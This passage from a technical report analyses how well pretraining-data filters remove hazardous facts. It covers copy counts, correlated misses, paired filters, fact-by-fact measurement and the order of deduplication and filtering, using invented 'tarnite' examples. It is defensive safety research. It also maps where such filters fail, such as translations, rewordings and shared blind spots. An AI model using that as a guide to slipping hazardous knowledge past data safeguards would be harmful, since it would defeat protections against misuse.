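| At least 5 | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| At least 10 | Below 0.001% | 3.1% |

Correlation between misses lowers the chance that any copy of a fact survives, but raises the chance of reaching any threshold of three or more copies. The expected number of surviving copies is one in both columns; correlation only concentrates them in fewer facts. A fact that survives has 5.1 copies on average when misses are correlated and 1.6 when they are independent. Correlation therefore helps the developer if a model can learn a fact from one copy, but hurts if learning takes five, since independent misses would then be nearly harmless.

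This reversal depends on how the threshold compares with k·m, the average number of surviving copies of a fact. In the mixed corpus, ten of the 500 copies of each common fact survive on average, so almost all of these facts are above a threshold of five if misses are independent. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the number above it from 48.6 to 10.6. Only 0.4 copies of each 20-copy fact survive on average, and correlation raises the number of these facts with five or more surviving copies from almost none to 6.5. Across the whole corpus, correlation reduces the number of facts above the threshold from 49 to 17 and the number with any surviving copy from 161 to 77.

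These figures depend on how realistic the beta distribution is, and 0.2 is an illustrative value, not a measurement. With these settings, about two thirds of the facts have a miss rate below 0.1%, while the 6% of facts with a miss rate above 10% account for about 70% of the missed copies. The model therefore predicts that the filter will remove every copy of 67% of the 500-copy facts. That is implausible for facts that appear in textbooks, translations, tables and forum threads, because a filter that catches a fact in one form may miss it in another. A more realistic model would probably give common facts a lower correlation, or let the miss rate vary by the form of the copy as well as by the fact. For common facts, its results would fall between the two columns.

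### How far K can be from recall

Some limits hold whatever the pattern of misses. Suppose every fact has k copies and every document states one fact. With N facts there are kN documents, and the filter misses m·k·N of them. The largest possible number of facts survives if each missed document states a different fact. That makes m·k·N surviving facts, or all N of them if k·m is 1 or more. The smallest number survives if the filter misses whole sets of k copies together, which leaves m·N. Therefore:

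max(0, 1 − k·m) ≤ K ≤ R

At 98% recall and ten copies per fact, K is between 80% and 98%. Independent misses give 81.7%, close to the worst case, because there are so few misses per fact that two seldom fall on the same one. The independent formula is therefore a reasonably cautious estimate for facts with about ten copies. At 50 copies, K can be anywhere from 0% to 98%, so 98% recall alone doesn't rule out that every fact has survived.

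K can also be higher than R when facts have different numbers of copies, as in the earlier example of eleven facts, and the gap can be large. Suppose one fact has 900 copies and the filter misses them all, while another 100 facts have one copy each and the filter catches them all. The filter has caught 100 of 1,000 documents, so R is 10%, but it has removed 100 of 101 facts, so K is 99%. A developer who saw only the recall might reject this filter, even though it removed every fact except one very common one.

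Independent misses cannot produce this result, because R^k is never larger than R, so the average of R^k over the facts can't be either. The filter has to be worse at catching the common facts than the rare ones. This could happen if the developer trained it on research papers and the common fact appears mostly in school textbooks. Whether the low recall matters depends on the missed fact. A fact found in 900 documents may be easy to look up anyway, but it may also be the one that makes the other 100 facts useful.

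The bounds also depend on each document stating only one fact. Suppose 100 facts appear once each, 91 in a single long review and the other nine in separate documents. If the filter misses only the review, its recall is 90%, but K is 9%. If it catches only the review, its recall is 10% and K is 91%. The formula 1 − R^k still works for a single fact if the filter misses that fact's copies independently and at the average rate. But long documents with many facts may have a different miss rate, and document recall counts each of them the same as a forum post.

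### Running two filters together

Since repeated facts require such high recall, a developer might run two filters and delete a document if either one flags it. A hazardous document survives only if both filters miss it. If each filter has a miss rate m of 2% and their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is m², or 0.04%. If the joint misses are also independent from copy to copy, a fact with 50 copies would survive with probability 2% instead of 64%. In the mixed corpus, the number of surviving facts would fall from 161 to about 12.

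Two filters with the same miss rate seldom have fully independent errors. If φ is the correlation between their misses across hazardous documents, the joint miss rate is:

m² + φ·m(1 − m)

| Correlation between the filters (φ) | Joint miss rate | Chance that a fact with 50 copies survives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 19.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 63.6% |

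If two filters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, their joint miss rate is almost eleven times as high as it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter catches only about half of what the first one misses.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions that voted on the answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. As Ganssle recounts on his blog, 27 programmers wrote versions from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the particular problem in their experiment.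 Because the programmers had worked separately, the shared failures suggest that some inputs are harder for everyone.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave when both were wrong and found that they often chose the same one, especially if the models were accurate. One pair with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This is discouraging for a developer who wants to combine two of the best available models, but the agreement rate doesn't translate directly into φ. A filter has only two verdicts, so two filters that are both wrong about a document must agree, and the joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong.

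*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to that quantity. It tested 15 models on the same legal questions. At least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly, so all 15 missed the other 1.6%. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have missed only about 0.003% of the questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions.

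The paper concludes that combining the models doesn't help, since nobody can tell which of the 15 is right without knowing the answer. Filters are easier to combine, because a developer who cares mainly about misses can delete whatever any filter flags without knowing which filter is right. This still leaves in the documents that every filter misses, and it removes more harmless text. In the corpus of 100,000 documents used earlier to define precision, one filter removed 980 hazardous documents and 420 harmless ones. Adding a second filter with the same scores and independent errors would raise these totals to about 1,000 and 838, and precision would fall from 70% to 54%.

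A filter is therefore best paired with one that fails for different reasons, even if the second filter's recall is lower. A multilingual classifier could catch Chinese copies that an English blocklist misses, while a second English blocklist would probably miss them too. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist and a classifier that were less different than they might appear. They trained the classifier partly on the papers that had supplied the blocklist terms. The blocklist had flagged all the web documents they added to the classifier's training data, so those documents included no examples of what the blocklist misses.

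In a milder version of their pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues deleted a document only if both filters flagged it. This spared harmless text but, as they acknowledge, missed more hazardous documents. If two independent filters each have a recall of 98%, requiring both to agree lowers the combined recall to 0.98², or 96%. A fact with 50 copies then has an 87% chance of surviving, compared with 64% for one filter.

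## Measuring removal fact by fact

A formula such as 1 − R^k depends on an assumption about which copies the filter misses. A developer with access to the corpus can instead list the facts, find the documents that state each one, run the filter, and count the facts that still have copies. Listing the facts and finding the documents are the hardest steps, and mistakes in either can make a filter look much better or much worse than it is.

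### Choosing the unit

The developer first has to decide what counts as one fact. A statement, such as "tarnite melts at 312 °C", is the easiest unit to search for in text. A question with its answer holds the same information, and the developer can also ask the trained model the question to compare what stayed in the data with what the model learned. For a procedure, the natural unit is a step, along with any quantity or condition the step needs to work.

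A procedure may be useless with one step missing, so a developer who counts surviving steps should also report how many whole procedures survive. Suppose a procedure has eight steps with ten copies each, all in separate documents, and a filter with 98% recall misses documents independently. Each step has an 18.3% chance that at least one copy survives, so one or two of the eight steps will typically survive, but all eight will survive only about once in 800,000 cases. The whole-procedure figure makes the filter look safer than it is if a reader can work out the missing steps, or if most of the steps are in standard textbooks and only one or two are rare.

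How broadly a fact is defined also changes the result. "How tarnite behaves when heated" might have 60 copies, 12 for each of five more specific statements. At 98% recall with independent misses, the broad fact survives with probability 70% and each specific statement with probability 22%. Fact-level removal, K, would be about 30% if the list uses the broad fact and 78% if it uses the specific statements, for the same filter and the same documents. A developer can use K to compare two filters only if both are scored on the same list.

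### Counting the survivors

The developer searches the corpus for documents that might state each fact on the list. A person or a language model then reads these documents and records which ones do. Suppose the list has six invented facts about tarnite, the search finds 200 documents that state one fact each, and the filter misses four of these documents.

| Fact | Copies | Removed | Surviving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
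| Tarnite is a sulphate | 120 | 118 | 2 |
| It melts at 312 °C | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| It turns green in water | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| It dissolves in vinegar | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| It cracks if cooled faster than 2 °C a minute | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Grinding it before firing prevents bubbles | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 196 | 4 |

Document recall is 196 out of 200, or 98%. Three of the six facts have no surviving copy, so K is 50%. If a model needs two copies to learn a fact (τ = 2), only the first fact still counts as surviving and K rises to 83%. If it needs three, K is 100%.

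Nobody knows the right threshold in advance, so the most useful thing to publish is the distribution of surviving copies: three facts with none, two with one and one with two. Readers can then apply their own threshold. If the developer also records how many copies of each fact existed before filtering, readers can compare the two sets of counts to see whether the misses were independent or concentrated on particular facts.

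A document that states several facts counts as a copy of each one, but it counts only once toward document recall. The copy counts in a fact-by-fact table can therefore add up to more than the number of documents.

Six facts are far too few for a reliable estimate. If K is 84% in a random sample of 200 facts, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The developer can save some effort by reading only the candidates that the filter kept, and by moving on to the next fact after confirming τ survivors. This shortcut gives K, but not the full distribution or the number of copies before filtering.

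### Subtopic recall, nuggets and facets

Search engine researchers have long scored results by the information they contain as well as by document. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* traces the idea to Goffman, who recognised in 1964 that a document's relevance depends on what the reader has already seen. For example, a second article with the same news gives the reader no new information.

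Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, turned this into a measure called subtopic recall. For a list of search results, it is the share of a topic's subtopics that at least one of the first n documents covers:

subtopic recall at n = (subtopics covered by documents 1 to n) / (all subtopics of the topic)

They tested search methods on 210,158 *Financial Times* articles, using 20 topics from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. Human assessors had read documents for each topic and listed its subtopics. The topic on uses of robots had 35, including spot welding and stock control. The 20 topics had between 7 and 56 subtopics each, with an average of 20.

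A filter's K follows directly from this measure. A fact survives if at least one kept document states it, so:

K = 1 − subtopic recall of the documents that the filter keeps

Two shortcuts that were acceptable for comparing search engines could hide facts that a filter missed. The assessors built their lists of subtopics from documents that the competing systems had submitted, so the lists left out any subtopic that no system found. Zhai and colleagues also assumed that any document the assessors had not judged covered no subtopic. They called this a strong assumption and hoped their ranking of the search methods would still be correct. With a filter, the unjudged documents are mostly the ones it kept, which include any surviving copies of a hazardous fact.

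They also concede that the size of a subtopic, and the test for whether a document covers it, are "inevitably vague and subjective". They judged coverage as yes or no, although a document may cover a subtopic in part. A developer would similarly have to decide whether a page that puts tarnite's melting point at "a little over 300 °C" counts as containing that fact.

TREC's assessors scored answers to questions in a similar way. They listed the pieces of information a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and marked some as vital. A developer could also mark vital facts, such as the one step that makes the rest of a procedure work, and report K for those separately.

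A weaker check is to measure document recall separately for each part of a topic. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, did this for a method that lawyers use to search large collections, in which a classifier picks documents for a person to judge and learns from those judgments. They wanted to know whether the method could reach high overall recall while missing a whole category of relevant documents. In their simulations, it reached high recall for every part of a topic.

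A developer could use the same check to see whether a filter has a blind spot, such as a missing blocklist entry for tarnite. But a filter could have 98% recall on a facet and still miss at least one copy of every common fact in that facet.

### Finding a fact and removing it

In United States lawsuits, each side must search its own electronic files for relevant documents and hand them over. The search must be reasonable, not perfect, and the parties often argue about whether to keep looking. Roitblat has argued in several papers that they can usually stop early. Roitblat (2022) argues in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* that a search can miss many documents without missing any facts, because the same information may be in several documents.

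With independent misses, the arithmetic supports him. A search finds a fact if it finds any one of its k copies, and a filter removes the fact only if it catches all of them:

chance that a search finds the fact = 1 − (1 − R)^k  
chance that a filter removes the fact = R^k

| Document recall | A search finds at least one of ten copies | A filter removes all ten copies |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 89.3% | 0.00001% |
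| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 99.99999% | 10.7% |
| 98% | Practically 100% | 81.7% |

When a fact has only one copy, the search is as likely to find it as the filter is to remove it. Each additional copy makes the search more likely to find the fact and the filter less likely to remove every copy. At 80% recall and ten copies, the search is almost certain to find the fact, while the filter has about a one in nine chance of removing it.

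Roitblat also cites a 1985 study in which Blair and Maron worked with lawyers on keyword searches. The lawyers stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only 20%. Roitblat takes their satisfaction as a sign that the 20% may have given them all the information they needed. The first row of the table makes this plausible for facts with ten copies. But the lawyers' satisfaction is weak evidence, because they could not have known about a fact that appeared only in documents they missed.

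In an experiment reported in *Is there something I'm missing?*, Roitblat (2020) took 1,676 social media messages that researchers had labelled as microaggressions, which are remarks expressing prejudice toward a marginalised group. He assigned each message to one of 100 topics, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. He then trained a classifier to pick these messages out from 2,000 others. It found 1,358 of them, a recall of 81.0%. Those messages covered all 100 topics, so the 318 it missed contained no additional ones.

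But the 318 messages the classifier missed covered 93 of the 100 topics. As a filter, it would have removed 81% of the documents but only seven of the topics. Another classifier, which chose its own training examples as in the method Cormack and Grossman studied, reached a recall of 81.3%. The messages it missed covered 92 topics, so it would have removed eight.

If the misses were independent, we would expect a result of about this size. With 1,676 messages spread evenly over 100 topics, about three topics would lose all their messages, and the number would be higher in the real data because some topics had only a few messages. However, these topics are groups of words and are much broader than facts. The first classifier had also trained on three quarters of the relevant messages, and its recall on the rest was only 75%.

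A larger experiment can be read in reverse in the same way. In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2021) used nearly 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 categories. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through each time to find at least one page from every category. The first 18.4% of the pages covered all 64 categories in 95% of the shuffles, and the first 6.7% did so in half of them.

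A searcher can therefore probably find every category with a recall of 18.4%. But a filter that misses pages at random and has a recall of 81.6% leaves a random 18.4% of the relevant pages in the corpus, so it would have a 95% chance of leaving every category on at least one page. At a recall of 93.3% the chance would still be about one half, and at 97.5% about one in ten. The categories are very broad, and even the rarest was on about 17 pages, so a list of specialist facts would give a much higher K.

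For the legal argument, Roitblat models the chance that the missed documents contain a topic that the found documents lack. He puts that chance at about 2.6% or less if a search with 80% recall has found 100,000 relevant documents. The developer of a filter instead needs the chance that the missed documents contain the topic at all, regardless of how many removed documents also contained it.

Correlated misses also have opposite effects on filtering and search. With ten copies and 80% recall, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 in the beta-binomial model increases the filter's chance of removing the fact from 11% to 32%. It also increases the chance that a search misses the fact completely, from one in ten million to about one in 500. Misses concentrated on the same facts are therefore the main danger for a searcher, while scattered misses are worse for a filter unless a model needs several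 copies to learn a fact.

### The test set behind one filter's 98%

The blocklist O'Brien and colleagues built is a useful example because much of its test set consists of several versions of the same sources. They had a language model rewrite each paper on the unwanted subjects three times and kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data, so that the filter could not train on one version and be tested on another.

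The test portion has 2,444 of these papers and 7,338 rewrites, for a total of 9,782 documents in almost complete sets of four. It also has the 1,027 web pages that the blocklist had already flagged and therefore could not miss.

The recall of 98.02% without these pages appears to cover the original papers and the rewrites together. The researchers do not spell this out, but it is consistent with the 98.21% they report with the pages included. Adding 1,027 pages that the filter is certain to catch to 9,782 documents with a recall of 98.02% gives 98.21%, whereas adding them to the 2,444 papers alone would give 98.61%.

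It is less clear which portion of the data the researchers used. The validation portion is almost the same size and fits the figures equally well. They tuned one of the blocklist's settings on that portion, so if they also measured recall there, the result may be slightly too high.

A recall of 98.02% over 9,782 documents means about 194 misses. If the misses were independent, the blocklist would catch all four versions of a paper with probability 0.9802^4, or about 92%, and about 188 of the 2,444 papers would survive in at least one version. The share of papers caught in every version could be as low as 92.1%, if each miss fell on a different paper, or as high as 98.0%, if the blocklist always missed all four versions together.

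O'Brien and colleagues report no such figure, nor separate recalls for papers, lectures, exams and articles. The versions of a paper share a subject and many technical terms, so the blocklist would tend to catch or miss them together. But a short exam has less room for listed terms than a full paper. If all the misses were rewrites, recall would be 100% on the papers and 97.4% on the rewrites. Anyone with the filter's verdict on each document could settle this by grouping the verdicts by source paper, with no new labelling.

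Even then, the result would be a K for papers, not for facts. A paper states many facts, and those that other papers in the test set repeat have more than four copies. Other facts have fewer, because the small model that wrote the exams and lectures probably left some details out. The WMDP questions would be better units, and the labelled papers include those the questions came from. But as O'Brien and colleagues note, the makers of the benchmark did not publish which question came from which paper, so somebody would have to match them again.

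### What the list and the search get wrong

No list of facts is complete, and the way a developer makes it affects K. It is safer to take the facts from specialists or reference works that played no part in building the filter than from the documents that the filter removed. The removed documents are easy to find and mostly on the right subject, but a list made from them would leave out any fact that the filter missed in every document, so K would be too high.

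A different error arises if the developer lists facts by sampling hazardous documents at random, because a fact with 500 copies is then 500 times as likely to come up as a fact with one. In the corpus of 1,000 facts used earlier, the 50 facts with 500 copies each account for four fifths of the documents. With 98% recall and independent misses, K measured on such a list would be about 15%, although the true figure is 84%. Weighting each sampled fact by 1/k corrects the error, as long as the developer has counted the copies correctly.

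A keyword search for surviving copies often misses the same ones as the filter. If an English blocklist missed a Chinese page, a search for the English name of tarnite won't find the page either, and the developer will record the fact as removed. Missed copies matter most for facts with a single surviving copy. If the search finds 70% of copies, it misses such a fact 30% of the time, compared with less than 3% for a fact with three surviving copies.

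Searching for pairs of names or terms, such as "tarnite" and "312", catches more rewordings but also returns many documents that don't state the fact. About two thirds of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues sampled didn't state it. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tracing what a model knows back to its training documents, gives the example of a text that mentions Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital of France.

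After filtering, the share of true matches can be far lower still. Suppose 300 documents contain both "tarnite" and "312". Of these, 100 give the melting point, and the other 200 are catalogues in which tarnite is item 312. A filter removes 98 of the true copies and 20 of the catalogues, which leaves two true copies among 182 matches, so the share of true matches falls from 33% to 1%. A developer who counted raw matches would conclude that the fact had survived in 182 documents, and might record many other facts as surviving when the filter had removed every copy. A person or a model therefore has to read the matches that the filter kept.

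Embeddings are a third way to search. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words or are in different languages. This helps with textbooks and translations but less with passing mentions, because the embedding of a long thread about kilns mostly reflects kilns. A page with the wrong melting point may also score as high as a page with the right one. Nadkarni and colleagues cite earlier work that used embeddings or short word sequences to measure how similar test questions were to training documents, and found that this similarity did not track how well models performed. That is only indirect evidence, because a document can state a fact whether or not a model learns from it.

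Scale also limits the choice. Nadkarni and colleagues consider anything more elaborate than a term search impractical across billions of documents. A term search would then have to find the candidates, and a more careful reader could reject false matches but not recover copies the search missed. To estimate how many it misses, a developer could write documents that state listed facts in different ways, including translations and passing mentions, add them to the corpus, and count how many the search finds. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that these planted copies resemble real ones.

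A list of hazardous facts is itself hazardous, because it gathers in one place what was scattered over thousands of documents, and specialists have checked it. The search results also show where to read more. Even WMDP's proxy papers are available only to people who register for access. Proxy facts would be safer to list, but they may be repeated a different number of times, and in different forms, than the dangerous facts. A developer that uses the real list can restrict access to a few people, run the matching on its own machines and publish only the counts.

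### Using the search for a second pass

Once a search has found the surviving copies, the developer can delete them. In the table of six tarnite facts, deleting the four remaining documents would raise K on the list from 50% to 100%. In Nadkarni and colleagues' setup, a document matches the list if it matches any item on it, so one pass over the corpus can handle every fact.

The gain can be large even if the list is short, because common facts are the most likely to survive. In the corpus of 1,000 facts, about 161 survive a filter with 98% recall. If the developer lists only the 300 facts with 20 or more copies, and the second pass finds every remaining copy of them, 28 facts survive, all of them rare facts that were not on the list.

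A search that is good enough to measure removal may still be too weak to use as a second filter, because a filter has to catch every copy of a fact. Suppose the search has a 90% chance of finding each copy that the first filter missed, independently of the others. If ten copies of a fact survived the first filter, the search will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to count the fact as surviving. But it will find all ten only 35% of the time, so deleting its matches will usually leave the fact in the data. In the corpus of 1,000 facts, about 69 facts would survive this second pass instead of 28.

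Deleting matches for common facts can also remove a lot of harmless text. Kandpal and colleagues lost about 30% of their corpus this way. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that removals on this scale also change word frequencies and the mix of text in the training data. Reading the matching documents before deleting them would save most of the harmless ones. Nadkarni and colleagues also give the option of editing a matching document instead of deleting it, which can mean changing only a few tokens. For example, cutting half a sentence about tarnite would leave the rest of the kiln thread intact.

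After a second pass, K on the same list no longer estimates K for hazardous facts in general, because the developer has deleted documents to remove the facts on that list. To keep a valid estimate, the developer can split the list at random, use one half for deletion and score the other. K may approach 100% on the deletion half but will barely change on the scoring half, except where a deleted document happened to state facts from both. K on the scoring half is the better guide to facts that nobody listed.

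The second pass cannot search for those facts directly because they are not on the list, but the documents it finds may still help improve the filter. If most of the surviving copies are forum threads, the developer can add labelled threads to the classifier's training data, and the new classifier may catch threads about unlisted facts. The developer can then use the held-back half of the list to test whether it does.

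## Near-duplicate clusters and the order of deduplication and filtering

Developers usually deduplicate a corpus as well as filter it, keeping one or a few documents from each cluster of identical or near-identical documents. This saves computation and makes models less likely to repeat training text word for word. Deduplication can delete thousands of copies of a hazardous fact, but a filter would have caught or missed most of these copies together. Documents that state the fact in different words give a filter the most chances to fail, and most of them stay in the corpus.

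### What each method merges

Exact hashing takes the least compute of any deduplication method. It keeps one document from each group with the same hash. This removes little besides mirrors, but raw web crawls contain so many mirrors that the step is still worthwhile. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built an open-weight model from 245 billion web pages. Extracting the text and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents.

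MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of words, often five words long, and estimates the Jaccard index of two documents, s. This is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Calculating s for every pair in a corpus of billions would take far too long, so the program compares short signatures instead:

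1. A hash function turns every five-word sequence in a document into a number, and the program records the smallest one. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s.
2. The program repeats this with many different hash functions and divides the results into buckets.
3. Two documents match if they agree on every number in at least one bucket. Programmers call this bucketing locality-sensitive hashing.

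Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 buckets of eight numbers each to build FineWeb, a large public corpus of web text. All eight numbers in a bucket agree with probability s^8, so:

chance that two documents match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20 numbers, which takes more computation but gives a sharper cut-off.

| Jaccard index (s) | 14 buckets of 8 | 450 buckets of 20 |
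|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Practically 100% |

Small edits lower the index quickly, because changing one word changes all five sequences that contain it. A 300-word page has 296 sequences. Changing nine scattered words lowers the index to 0.74, and changing 20 lowers it to about 0.5, where FineWeb's settings detect only one such pair in 20. A rewritten description of tarnite's melting point changes far more words, so MinHash leaves almost all rewordings in place, along with translations, tables and passing mentions.

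MinHash can also group pages that state different facts, such as a website's nearly identical pages on 200 minerals. A program that keeps one of these pages at random deletes the other 199 and their melting points, probably including tarnite's, even though no filter was involved.

Lee and colleagues also deleted repeated passages from inside documents. They joined the whole corpus into one long string and sorted every position alphabetically by the text that follows it. Repeated passages end up next to each other in this sorted list, called a suffix array, so a single scan finds them. If two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the program cuts it from one of them. The sentence "tarnite melts at 312 °C" is too short to qualify, but a quoted paragraph is long enough. If the program cuts that paragraph from the original paper and leaves it on a hobby blog, it keeps the copy that a filter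 is more likely to miss.

Embedding-based methods compare meaning instead of wording. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) computed an embedding for each document, sorted the embeddings into 11,000 groups and compared documents only within a group. It treated two items as duplicates if their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, was above a threshold. On a collection of 440 million images, the same approach reduced the number of comparisons from 1.9 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^12.

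Abbas and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, such as two sentences with the same structure and a few synonyms exchanged. They distinguish these from semantically redundant data, such as photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks. Ten documents about tarnite's melting point, each written by a different person, are redundant in this sense, and a strict threshold will keep all ten. A looser threshold would merge more of them, but it would also merge pages that cover the same subject and state different facts.

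Some developers are moving away from aggressive merging for this reason. *CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the usual fixed threshold (for example, 0.95) with a weighted vote for pairs that score between 0.90 and 1.00, partly to preserve more technical documents. Passing mentions are even harder to merge. Embedding a document in chunks doesn't help if the program then averages the chunk embeddings, as in *ManufactuBERT* (2025).

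A deduplicated corpus therefore still contains many documents with similar content. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated educational corpus. They measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. In samples of more than about ten million documents, the neighbours were closer than the trend in smaller samples predicted.

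Kazdan and colleagues also compared how a text and its translation would change a model's weights. The two changes had little in common in weaker models but grew more similar as models became more capable. A Chinese translation can therefore be close to a repeat of the English text for a capable model, even though an English filter would have to catch it separately.

### Effective copies

Suppose 50 documents give the melting point of tarnite, but only ten people wrote them, and each person's text appears on five nearly identical pages. If the filter keeps or removes all five together, it makes ten separate decisions, not 50, so the fact has ten effective copies. At 98% recall, the chance that the fact survives filtering is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. With 50 separate decisions, it would be 64%.

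Deduplicating first doesn't change the 18%, because the filter still makes the same ten decisions, each now about a single page. But deduplicating first does cut the expected number of surviving copies from 1 to 0.2.

| | 50 separate verdicts | Ten clusters of five | Ten clusters, deduplicated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected surviving copies | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least 1 survives | 63.6% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
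| Chance that at least 2 survive | 26.4% | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| Chance that at least 5 survive | 0.3% | 18.3% | Below 0.001% |

Without deduplication, copies of this fact survive in groups of five. Deduplication therefore helps little if a model can learn the fact from one document, but a lot if it needs several.

The number of clusters is only an estimate of the number of effective copies. It is too low if the filter classifies pages in the same cluster differently, and too high if one weakness of the filter affects several clusters.

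### One filter, two recall figures

Deduplication can change a filter's recall without changing which facts it removes. Suppose a filter catches all 900 copies of one hazardous page and 50 of 100 other hazardous pages that appear once each. Before deduplication, its recall is 95% (950 of 1,000 documents). After deduplication, the 900 copies count as one document, so its recall is about 50% (51 of 101). The same 50 hazardous pages remain in the corpus in both cases.

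Deduplication can also raise recall. The filter in the earlier example had 10% recall because it caught 100 single documents and missed all 900 copies of one fact. If those copies were mirrors, deduplication would raise its recall to 99%.

In both examples, recall after deduplication equals fact-level removal, K, if each distinct page states a different fact. This equality no longer holds when people reword a fact, because deduplication leaves the rewordings as separate documents.

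A recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test documents included duplicates. The 98% that O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist is closer to recall on deduplicated data, because a paper with hundreds of mirrors on the web counted no more in their test set than a paper with none.

### Which step comes first

The order of deduplication and filtering affects which facts survive only when the filter gives different verdicts to pages in the same cluster. If a developer filters first, a cluster's content survives when the filter misses any one of its pages. If the developer deduplicates first, the content survives only when the filter misses the one page that was kept.

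A developer can also find the clusters, filter every page, and delete a whole cluster if the filter flags any page in it. The fact then survives in a cluster only if the filter misses every page. For a single cluster of k pages with independent verdicts, this lowers the chance that the fact survives from 1 − R^k to m^k. With 50 pages and 98% recall, the chance falls from 64% to practically zero.

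The next table shows the results of applying each method to the 50 pages about tarnite. The middle column uses the earlier beta-binomial model, with an assumed correlation of 0.8 between misses within a cluster.

| Chance that the fact survives | Identical verdicts in a cluster | Correlation of 0.8 | Independent verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter first, then deduplicate | 18.3% | 25.3% | 63.6% |
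| Deduplicate first, then filter | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Delete a cluster if any page is flagged | 18.3% | 11.8% | Below 0.001% |

Real clusters probably resemble the first two columns, so deleting whole clusters is less powerful than m^k suggests.

Deleting a whole cluster when the filter flags any of its pages can also remove a lot of harmless text. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, independently of one another, the developer will lose 39.5% of harmless 50-page clusters and 99% of harmless 500-page clusters. Requiring at least five flags before deleting a 50-page cluster would reduce the loss to about one harmless cluster in 7,000 and still remove almost every hazardous cluster, but only if the verdicts are independent. If all 50 pages get the same verdict, the developer loses 1% of harmless clusters and keeps 2% of hazardous ones, however many flags the rule requires.

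Clustering errors increase the number of harmless pages lost when a filter deletes whole clusters. FineWeb's method puts two pages in the same cluster if both match a third, even if they don't match each other. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, another method for finding near-duplicates, wrongly matched long documents, so BigScience stopped using its matches to delete documents longer than 6,000 characters. In ordinary deduplication, a wrong match removes one of two documents. A rule that deletes clusters can remove every page wrongly grouped with a single hazardous page, including the other 199 pages on the mineral website.

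When a developer deduplicates first, which page it keeps also matters. A random choice, as in FineWeb, leaves a page with an average chance of being caught by the filter. SemDeDup keeps the item least similar to the centre of its group, which raises the miss rate if filters are worse at recognising unusual documents. Reflection ranks documents by source and quality and removes the lower-ranked one of each pair. A developer could instead keep the page with the highest hazard score and delete it if the score is above the threshold. This has the same effect as deleting every cluster that contains a flagged page, including the same false alarms.

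In practice, the order may depend on how much computation each step requires. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, notes that developers usually leave deduplication until last because it requires so much computation. But deduplicating first makes more sense when the hazard classifier also requires a lot of computation, because it then has far fewer pages to score. A developer who wants to keep the duplicates for other reasons can score one page from each cluster and apply the result to the rest.

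### What developers do

O'Brien and colleagues filtered an already deduplicated version of DCLM, a public collection of web text. The other corpora discussed here are general, and their filters select by quality, language or adult content rather than hazardous knowledge. They still indicate how many near-duplicates a hazard filter is likely to face.

FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive that revisits much of the web several times a year. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all the snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the text with duplicates left in. In a snapshot from 2013, they found that the tenth of the text they had kept was worse than the rest, with more advertisements and lists of keywords, because deduplication had removed the better pages, which reappeared in later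 snapshots.

They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. A page that stays online can appear once in every snapshot, up to 96 times, and if a hazard filter misses it, all the copies may stay. They also tried keeping one document per web address, which removed another 71.5% of the tokens but produced worse models.

How many of these copies a model is trained on depends on how much of the corpus the developer uses. Penedo and colleagues simulated 100 identical snapshots with 20 trillion tokens in total. A random sample of one trillion tokens would contain a given page about five times on average, while almost every page in a sample of one billion tokens was unique.

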